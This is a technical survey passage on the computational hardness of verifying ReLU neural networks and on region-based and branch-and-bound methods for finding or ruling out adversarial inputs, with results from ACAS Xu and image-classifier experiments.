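The one-region program cannot distinguish satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones. At the centre, the input of every literal ReLU is exactly zero, so the reference input lies on the border of many linear regions. Katz and colleagues had remarked that it was unclear how the 2016 method should treat such points. If one counts these ReLUs as inactive, as Bastani and colleagues do, only the negative contributions remain, so g is at most 0 throughout the region and the program is infeasible for every formula. Fixing the modes differently requires deciding for each variable whether x lies above or below ½, which amounts to choosing a truth assignment, so finding the right region means finding an assignment that satisfies the formula.

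Wurm describes another network with this property. It has two hidden layers and outputs the number of true clauses at every corner and 0 at the centre. No input gives a higher value than the corner it rounds to. With the threshold m − ½, this network turns any 3-SAT formula into an adversarial search without using Håstad's theorem. Soltanalian's network could do the same with the threshold (m − ½)/3, but he needs the wider gap for his result about noise.

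A radius of ½ is large when inputs run from 0 to 1, but shrinking the radius alone does not make the problem easier for arbitrary networks. One can shrink the ball to any radius ε without changing the answer by multiplying the first layer's weights by 1/(2ε) and adjusting the biases. For ε = 0.01, the weights become 50 times as large.

### Noise on the weights

Hard instances of this kind might depend on exact coincidences, such as dozens of ReLUs switching at the same point, which small random changes to the weights would destroy. Researchers have given a similar explanation for the speed of the simplex method, which is that slight noise removes its worst cases.

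Soltanalian tests this idea for exact verification. An adversary chooses the network, and every weight and bias then receives independent Gaussian noise. In his theorem, the original weights lie between −1 and 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005. He proves that no exact verifier runs in polynomial expected time on all networks perturbed this way, unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem in polynomial time with a small probability of error.

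The proof relies on the maximum of g being at least m/60 away from the threshold in both cases before the noise is added. The noise can shift the output by an amount proportional to m, but at this noise level the shift is almost always below m/60. The answer changes with probability at most e^(−m/8), or about 0.03% for 64 clauses. Someone with a fast verifier for noisy networks could therefore add the noise, run the verifier and get the answer for the original formula.

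The argument would fail if the gap did not grow. Soltanalian joined up to 128 copies of the eight-clause network and measured how much noise his error bound could tolerate in half of the trials. As copies were added, the tolerable noise stayed at about 0.0011 when every copy contributed to the gap, but fell from 0.0012 to 0.0000085 when only one did.

### Few inputs or few layers

Networks with few inputs might also be easy, because they have far fewer linear regions than conceivable activation patterns. With two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs, each ReLU switches along a line in the plane. The 100 lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, compared with 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, activation patterns.

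*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) analyses the general case. A network with d inputs, at most n neurons per hidden layer and ℓ layers, including the output layer, has on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. Listing them all and solving linear programs in each takes about n^((ℓ−1)d) steps, multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the problem. The running time is polynomial for fixed d and ℓ, but because both are in the exponent, the method quickly becomes impractical as either grows.

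Froese and colleagues prove that this simple method is essentially optimal if the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* holds. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^(o(n)), where o(n) is any quantity that grows more slowly than n. An algorithm that ran in time 2^(√n), for example, would refute it. Like the weaker assumption that P and NP differ, the hypothesis is unproved.

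Their basic construction starts from a graph whose nodes have c different colours and asks for c nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to one another. The network has one input per colour and a single hidden layer. Each node has its own whole number, and the network adds up two kinds of spikes:

- For each colour, a spike reaches 1 when the input equals the number of a node of that colour.
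- For each pair of colours, a spike reaches 1 when the two inputs add up to the sum belonging to an edge between nodes of those colours. The numbers are chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum.

If the nodes sought exist, all the spikes can reach 1 together and the maximum output is c + c(c − 1)/2. Otherwise the maximum is at least 1 lower. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed to find such nodes has an exponent that grows in proportion to c, which here is the number of inputs.

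Froese and colleagues let the inputs range over the whole space, but restricting them to a ball would not make the problem easier. The output can exceed the lower of the two values only if every input is close to a number that represents a node, so restricting the inputs to a large enough box gives the same answer. With a threshold halfway between the two values, the problem is an adversarial search around the centre of the box, unless the output at the centre already exceeds the threshold.

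Depth also makes the problem hard. If the number of layers is unlimited, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single input. In the network used to prove this, the first layers extract the digits of the input one by one. Each digit selects a variable of a logical formula, and the later layers evaluate the formula.

"Essentially optimal" refers to how the exponent grows. The results rule out any algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than (ℓ + d)², and the simple method's exponent, (ℓ − 1)d, can grow that fast. They do not rule out reducing the exponent by a constant factor. Froese and colleagues leave open whether an exponent of cd with c below 1 is possible, and such an exponent would save a great deal of time.

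### Why small balls are often easier

These theorems describe the worst case over all networks. For a particular network and ball, the number of unstable ReLUs gives a more informative limit. With k unstable ReLUs, at most 2ᵏ activation patterns are possible, so solving at most 2ᵏ linear programs settles the query. When k = 0, one program is enough because the whole ball lies in the same region as the reference input.

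In the small network with x* = 0, one linear program is enough up to ε = 1, two up to ε = 3, and four beyond that.

For a fixed network, shrinking the ball narrows the range of every ReLU's input, so k can fall but never rise. Katz and colleagues measured how the radius affects the running time on one of the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs. The table shows the time in seconds for three of their reference inputs.

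| Radius | Input 1 | Input 3 | Input 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 135 (found) | 863 | 14,560 |
| 0.075 | 239 (found) | 436 | 4,344 |
| 0.05 | 24 (found) | 99 | 1,331 |
| 0.025 | 609 | 53 | 221 |
| 0.01 | 57 | 1 | 6 |

"Found" means that Reluplex found an adversarial input. In all other cases, it proved that there was none. For input 5, the proof was more than 2,000 times faster at the smallest radius than at the largest. But the time does not always fall with the radius. Input 1 took longer at 0.025, where Reluplex had to prove that no adversarial input existed, than at 0.05, where it only had to find one.

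Katz and colleagues did not report k for these runs, but other observations suggest that undecided ReLU modes were the main source of difficulty. After Reluplex had fixed the modes of about 10% of the ReLUs, tighter bounds often settled the rest. The commercial solver Gurobi answered three of eight simple test queries within about a second each, without splitting into cases. It exceeded the four-hour limit on the other five, which required splitting.

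The worst-case numbers are far larger than the work such searches need. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. The region formula gives 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹, and there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, conceivable patterns. Yet Reluplex proved one property for 41 of these networks with about 1.5 million splits in total, roughly 37,000 per network, though it ran out of time on four others.

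Even k can greatly overstate the difficulty. In Soltanalian's network, all 3m literal ReLUs are unstable in every ball around the centre. But if no input moves by more than t from the centre, every distance δ is at least ½ − t, and the expression for a clause limits the output to m(t − 1/6). This is below the threshold of 19m/60 whenever t is below 29/60, so a short calculation rules out adversarial inputs at those radii, whichever formula the network encodes. The hard cases have radii between 29/60 and ½.

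NP-hardness rules out an algorithm that is fast on every network, but it does not determine how hard a typical trained network is to verify. Soltanalian notes that his theorem does not rule out polynomial-time algorithms when few neurons are unstable or when training produces large margins. Froese and colleagues are more cautious. Their hardness result holds even for networks with one hidden layer and only a few weights of moderate size per neuron, so sparse connections and small weights do not make a network easy to verify. They consider it unclear which further assumptions would be natural and whether networks trained on real data satisfy them.

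## Searching many linear regions

The one-region linear program misses the adversarial input at x = 1.5 in the small network because its region ends at x = 1. Solving a second linear program in the region across that border finds it. Most networks have far too many regions to examine one by one, so a wider search has to choose among them. The search proves nothing about the remaining regions unless it can rule them out without solving a program for each.

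### Crossing the nearest border

In an appendix, Croce and colleagues sketch a search that starts in the region of the reference input x* and adds one neighbouring region at a time:

1. Solve the one-region program for x*. Let u be the smallest distance found so far, or infinity if there is no solution.
2. Calculate the distance from x* to every border of the region.
3. If u is no larger than the distance to the nearest uncrossed border, stop. No adversarial input is nearer than u.
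4. Otherwise, flip the ReLU that switches at that border, recompute the affine map and the inequalities, and solve the program for the new region.
5. Lower u if the new solution is nearer, add the new region's borders to the list, and go back to step 3.

In the small network with x* = 0, the first program gives u = 2, and the borders are at distances 1 and 3. The first border is closer than u, so the search flips h₂ and solves the program for x ≥ 1, where the margin is 9 − 6x. This lowers u to 1.5. The next border is farther away than that, so 1.5 is the exact distance to the nearest adversarial input, and the search does not need to enter the third region.

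The stopping rule works because a straight line from x* to an adversarial input in an unvisited region must cross a border that the search has not yet crossed. If all such borders are at least u away from x*, so is the adversarial input. When the network has several inputs, the border of one ReLU can run along several visited regions, with a different neighbouring region on the other side of each, so the search must record every crossing separately. Croce and colleagues note that a full description would need to distinguish several cases.

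If the search ends early, the distance to the nearest uncrossed border is still a proven lower bound on the pointwise robustness ρ. Croce and colleagues searched at most five neighbouring regions. The table shows the average lower bounds, in Euclidean distance, for networks trained with their penalty for nearby borders. The last column gives the bounds from Wong and Kolter's dual method.

| Images and network | One region | With neighbours | Dual method |
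|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 1 hidden layer | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Handwritten digits, 10 hidden layers | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Clothing, 1 hidden layer | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Clothing, 10 hidden layers | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Searching extra regions always helped here, but the dual method, which does not visit individual regions, gave better bounds in every case. Crossing into a new region raises the lower bound only as far as the next border, and these networks have 1,024 ReLUs whose borders may lie close together.

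### Sampling regions at random

A search can also start from a known adversarial input and look for a nearer one in the adjoining region. Croce and Hein explain that this fails in practice because the solution of a one-region program typically lies where several borders meet, so there is no single adjoining region. Where 20 borders meet, there can be more than a million regions.

Their attack therefore picks regions by drawing random points:

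1. Take a first adversarial input from DeepFool, a fast gradient-based attack, and move it along the line towards x* until it reaches the point where the label changes.
2. Solve the one-region program for x* and keep the nearer of the two results.
3. *Exploration:* keep a pool of ten adversarial inputs, draw ten random points near each, and solve the program for the region of every point. A result enters the pool if it is less than 1.5 times as far from x* as the best one and nearer than the worst one in the pool. Do this five times.
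4. *Local search:* draw ten more points around the best adversarial input and solve the program for each region.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 twice, sampling within a half and then a third of the current best distance.

This adds up to at most 1,531 regions. Large regions are more likely to contain a random point, so the attack favours them.

Croce and Hein compared the results with exact Euclidean distances on two small digit classifiers, using 50 images for each. The table shows how many times larger than necessary the perturbations were.

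| Attack | 50 ReLUs: mean | Worst | 65 ReLUs: mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random regions | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.027 | 1.455 | 1.069 | 1.452 |
| L-BFGS | 1.275 | 2.294 | 1.018 | 1.346 |
| DeepFool | 1.123 | 1.606 | 1.143 | 1.595 |

The region attack found the nearest adversarial input every time and took at most about two seconds per image. The mixed-integer program took more than 1,000 seconds in the researchers' own implementation, which they thought might not be optimal. But only the mixed-integer program could prove that the inputs were the nearest.

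On 18 larger networks with up to 10,240 ReLUs, the Carlini-Wagner attack's perturbations were on average 1.3% to 9.0% larger than the region attack's in 16 cases and slightly smaller in the other two. Results on individual images varied much more, and for one image the region attack's perturbation was 3.7 times as large as the Carlini-Wagner attack's. More sampling improves the region attack, but slowly. Croce and Hein selected 79 images on which the Carlini-Wagner attack had been clearly better and ran their own attack seven times in succession, starting each time from the last result. It then found a smaller perturbation than the Carlini-Wagner attack on 24 of them.

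These comparisons show that the one-region program becomes much more effective when it can start from many points instead of only x*. They date from 2018, so they do not show how the method would compare with current attacks.

### Visiting every region

Vincent and Schwager (2020), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, describe a method that visits every linear region of a polyhedral input set:

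1. Choose a point inside a region, run the network on it and record the activation pattern.
2. Write down the region's inequalities and remove the redundant ones. To test an inequality of the form aᵀx ≤ b, maximise aᵀx under all the others. If the maximum is at most b, the inequality is redundant.
3. Each remaining inequality describes a border with a neighbouring region. Work out the neighbour's activation pattern and add it to a list unless it is already there.
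4. Take the next pattern from the list and return to step 2. Stop when the list is empty.

The method reaches every region because any two are connected by a chain of neighbours. In the small network, the walk from x = 0 finds borders at −3 and 1, each shared with a neighbouring region. In the region x ≥ 1, the inequality x + 3 ≥ 0 is redundant because x + 3 is at least 4 there. The method therefore never tries the fourth activation pattern, which no input produces.

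Step 3 sometimes requires more than one flip. Suppose the small network had another ReLU that received only h₂. Its input would be zero for all x ≤ 1, and it would become active together with h₂ beyond that border. An extended version of the paper, Vincent and Schwager (2022), also titled *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, proves that a ReLU can change mode at a border only if its own border coincides with the border being crossed or its input is zero throughout the current region.

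Reachable sets take little additional work to compute. Applying each region's affine map to the region gives its part of the forward reachable set. Its part of the backward set consists of the points that satisfy both the region's inequalities and those for O, written in terms of x. To answer a yes-or-no query, the search can stop at the first region where this combined system has a solution.

Exact methods that work layer by layer give no result until they finish. Tests on four of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs, show the difference. The tests checked whether a network ever outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The table gives times in seconds. "Face lattice" was the fastest layer-by-layer method at the time, and Marabou is a complete verifier.

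| Network | Violation | RPM | Face lattice | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₁,₇ | found | 0.01 | 6.66 | 0.70 |
| N₁,₈ | found | 0.01 | 5.45 | 1.49 |
| N₃,₈ | none | 19.72 | 9.35 | 40.13 |
| N₅,₆ | none | 31.92 | 17.28 | 54.07 |

When a violation existed, RPM must have found it in one of the first regions it visited. To prove that there was none, RPM had to visit every region, and it took about twice as long as the face-lattice method.

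The same method can follow a system over time, because applying a network 50 times in a row is equivalent to running one network with 50 times as many layers. Vincent and Schwager did this with a network of 12 ReLUs that predicts the motion of a damped pendulum. The combined network had 600 ReLUs but only 2,781 regions, and computing its forward reachable set took 87 seconds on a laptop. The backward reachable set revealed an error in the learned model. Only starting positions on one side led close to the resting position after 50 steps, whereas a real pendulum behaves symmetrically.

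The largest example models an aircraft that steers along a runway using camera images. The calculation took 44 hours and found 93,298 regions. A network generates the images from the aircraft's position and heading, so the search space has only two dimensions.

This restriction to few inputs is essential. Vincent and Schwager's rule of thumb is that a network with N ReLUs and n inputs has about Nⁿ activation patterns. For 300 ReLUs, this gives 90,000 patterns with two inputs but about 2.4 trillion with five. The ACAS Xu queries were feasible because they covered only part of the input space. An adversarial search on an image has hundreds or thousands of inputs.

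### Branch and bound

*Branch and bound* avoids visiting every region by handling many of them together. It begins with the whole input set and computes a lower bound on the margin, using a relaxation such as the triangle. If the bound is positive, the set contains no witness. If it is not, and the search has not found a witness, the search picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem into two parts, one with the ReLU active and one with it inactive. It then repeats the process on each part, discarding any part with a positive bound and all the regions in it.

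If the search has to fix every ReLU, it is left with the linear program for a single region. The program of Bastani and colleagues is therefore the leaf of this tree where every ReLU has the same mode as at x*.

Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, illustrate the method with a network that has two inputs, x₁ from −1 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 1, and the output

−ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The query is whether the output can be −0.5 or less. If the first ReLU is inactive, x₁ is at most 0. Then x₁ − x₂ is also at most 0, so the second ReLU is inactive too and the output is 0. The search can discard this case without another split. When the first ReLU is active, the input (0.3, 0.7) gives −0.6, so the answer is yes.

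The choice of which ReLU to split on can greatly affect the size of the tree. In the earlier network, with margin 0.6 + 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.5), the relaxation gave a lower bound of −0.15, although the true minimum on [−1, 1] is 0.1. One split on the ReLU with input x + 0.5 proved the margin positive. If we add a term ReLU(w) to the margin, where w is a second input from −1 to 1, the relaxed bound is still −0.15. Splitting on ReLU(w) first leaves the bound at −0.15 in both parts, so each part needs a further split and the tree has four leaves instead of two. Each unhelpful split near the top can double the work below it.

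Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, therefore spend more time on the first splits. Their method tries out several candidates, simulates a second split after each, and measures the progress. In Marabou it counts how many other ReLUs each split makes stable. If a split settles a of them in one part and b in the other, its score is

ab / (a + b + 1).

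A split that settles nine ReLUs in one part and one in the other scores about 0.8, while a split that settles five in each scores about 2.3. The formula scores balanced splits higher because a part in which little has changed remains almost as hard as the original problem. The simulation can also show that another ReLU is active in both parts. That ReLU is then active for every input, so the search never has to split on it. With lookahead, Marabou and α,β-CROWN solved up to 57% more queries.

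Swisa and Katz instead trained a program by reinforcement learning to choose the splits in Marabou. It reduced the average time by 6% to 56%, depending on the test and the built-in rule it was compared with. Training took about two hours, so the approach suits cases with many queries about the same network.

### Looking for witnesses in the tree

Verifiers usually continue with the part that has the lowest bound. This produces a wide, shallow tree, which is useful for proving that no adversarial input exists but reaches few leaves. *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) changes the search order to find adversarial inputs. Its method, BaB-Attack, runs two components in parallel.

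The first works down from the top of the tree. It splits on several ReLUs at once and computes bounds for all the resulting parts on graphics processors. It discards parts with a positive bound and randomly selects a limited number of the others to keep, favoring those with lower bounds. Initially, a part with a bound of −20 is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one with a bound of −10. After several rounds, many ReLU modes are fixed, and a mixed-integer solver searches the most promising parts for an adversarial input.

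The second component starts from the leaves. Ordinary attacks supply a pool of near misses, which are inputs with a small positive margin. BaB-Attack takes the activation pattern of one near miss, frees some of the ReLUs, and gives the resulting small mixed-integer program to a solver. If it freed none, this would be the one-region program, started from a near miss instead of x*. Each freed ReLU can double the number of activation patterns the program covers. The pool also helps the search from above, which can fix ReLUs to modes the near misses share.

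BaB-Attack is intended for difficult cases. In the conference slides *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang defines these as images that no verifier could prove robust and for which both AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, and 500 restarts of projected gradient descent (PGD) had failed. PGD repeatedly changes the input in the direction that lowers the margin and moves it back whenever it leaves the permitted set. BaB-Attack found adversarial inputs in some of these cases and was about ten times faster than a general mixed-integer solver. Its developers have since built it into α,β-CROWN.

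If BaB-Attack finds no adversarial input, one may still exist, because it abandons parts of the search space that may contain one. Returning to them later would make the method complete, but Zhang and colleagues consider this infeasible in many cases because of the time and memory required.

### A local solver that also chooses the region

Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, combine branch and bound with a different way of finding low margins. For each unstable ReLU with input s and output z, they introduce two non-negative numbers p and q and require

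s = p − q, z = p and p·q = 0.

At least one of p and q must be zero, so p equals s when s is positive and 0 otherwise. This describes the ReLU exactly without binary variables. However, it introduces the product p·q, which is not linear. The solver can reduce the margin to a local minimum but cannot rule out a lower one elsewhere.

The solver's solution is still the best in its linear region if exactly one of p and q is positive for every unstable ReLU and the constraints satisfy a standard regularity condition. An unstable ReLU is active if p is positive and inactive if q is positive, so the activation pattern is then unambiguous, and small changes to the input do not alter it. Near the solution, the problem is therefore the linear program for that region, and every local minimum of a linear program is global. In this case, a single run of the solver both finds a region and solves its linear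 program.

The solver can stop in a region with no adversarial input even when another region contains one. In the small network with x* = 0 and ε = 1.75, a solver that starts on the left can stop at x = −1.75, where the margin is 0.25. For h₂, p is 0 and q is 2.75, so the activation pattern is unambiguous, and no permitted input in this region has a lower margin. But the margin at x = 1.75 is −1.5, so that input is adversarial.

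The condition on p and q also sometimes fails in practice. In tests on 100 photographs, p and q were both practically zero for a few ReLUs, usually fewer than five and never more than ten. Solvers also allow tiny violations of p·q = 0, so it is still necessary to run the network on the result.

E-Globe uses the lowest margin found as an upper bound on the true minimum, and β-CROWN computes lower bounds for the parts of the search tree. E-Globe also uses the local solver's activation pattern to help choose which ReLU to split next. The search ends when the upper bound is negative, the lower bound is positive, or the two are close enough. If they are close but on opposite sides of zero, the search has not determined whether the true minimum is negative, so Li and colleagues classify the method as incomplete.

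The printed algorithm computes the lower bound incorrectly. After a split, it keeps the *largest* of the old bound and the bounds for the two parts, but a lower bound for the whole problem must be the *smallest* of the bounds for all remaining parts. In the small network at ε = 1.75, splitting on h₂ gives bounds of 0.25 and −1.5. Keeping 0.25 would certify the network as safe even though x = 1.5 is adversarial. The accompanying explanation refers to all remaining parts, so the mistake may be only in the formula.

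Li and colleagues compared the local solver with PGD on a photograph classifier with 512 ReLUs. The table shows how many of 100 images they counted an upper bound for, and how far the bounds were, on average, from the true minimum.

| Radius | PGD: images | PGD: gap | E-Globe: images | E-Globe: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21 | 0.17 | 100 | 0.0005 |
| 0.03 | 42 | 0.204 | 100 | 0.003 |

The gaps clearly favour E-Globe. The image counts are less informative, because the researchers counted a bound for PGD only when it found an adversarial input, which no attack can do where none exists. The margin of every input PGD tries is a valid upper bound, even if the input is not adversarial. PGD was also far faster, at 0.002 seconds per image.

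The comparison with mixed-integer programming is similarly limited, because the mixed-integer program also proves that its minimum is the true one, which the local solver cannot do. On ten images of handwritten digits at radius 0.1, the local solver took 1.4 seconds on average and came within about 4% of the true minimum, while the mixed-integer program took 161 seconds. On the photographs, the mixed-integer program was typically about 100 times slower once a query had more than 120 binary variables, and it often reached the time limit of 2,500 seconds. Li and colleagues tested the full method, including the lower bounds, in detail on a single difficult image, where the speed-up depended strongly on how large a gap between the bounds they accepted.

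### General queries and adversarial searches

Most of these methods were developed for one kind of query. The table shows which queries the published tests used and when a method can prove that no witness exists.

| Method | Queries tested | Proof of absence |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest border | adversarial | up to the distance reached |
| Random regions | adversarial | never |
| RPM | general | after visiting every region |
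| Marabou with learned splits | both | given enough time |
| BaB-Attack | adversarial | only if it returns to abandoned parts |
| E-Globe | adversarial | if the lower bound is positive |

Swisa and Katz's tests show that a complete verifier can treat both kinds of problem in nearly the same way. They used Marabou for 180 queries about the safety rules of the ACAS Xu networks and for 3,000 searches around individual inputs, and trained only the rule for choosing splits separately for each group.

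With small changes, the adversarial methods can also handle general queries. The nearest-border search needs a starting point in I and the inequalities for I and O in each region. For example, to find a margin of −5 or less on [−3, 3] in the small network, it can start at x = 0. The first region has no solution, but the second has one at x = 7/3, which is nearer than the next border at distance 3. If no region had a solution, the search could stop once the next border was at least as far away as the most distant point of I.

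BaB-Attack and E-Globe minimise a single number, so they suit output sets described by one inequality. If a set is described by several inequalities, the search can minimise the largest violation, which a few extra ReLUs can compute. Discarding part of the tree is even simpler, because it only requires showing that one of the inequalities fails throughout that part.

### What exact verifiers can handle now

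The annual competition gives the broadest picture of current verifiers. The 2025 competition had eight teams, 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones, Kaulen and colleagues report. The tools ran on rented computers of equal cost, and teams had to choose their settings before the final queries were made public. Some of those queries were about the image classifier mentioned earlier, which has 138 million weights and biases. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues again ran all tools on standard hardware, with settings supplied by the tools' developers.

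Whether a verifier can settle queries about a network depends on more than the network's size. Croce and colleagues trained convolutional networks of identical design on handwritten digits, with and without their penalty for nearby borders. They gave a mixed-integer solver up to two minutes for each of 1,000 images at a radius of 0.1. On the network trained without the penalty, the solver ran for almost 2,000 minutes and settled about 1% of the queries. On the networks trained with the penalty, it took between 35 and 79 minutes and settled at least 99.3%. The penalty moves the borders of the linear regions away from the images, which leaves fewer unstable ReLUs within the radius and so fewer regions to search.
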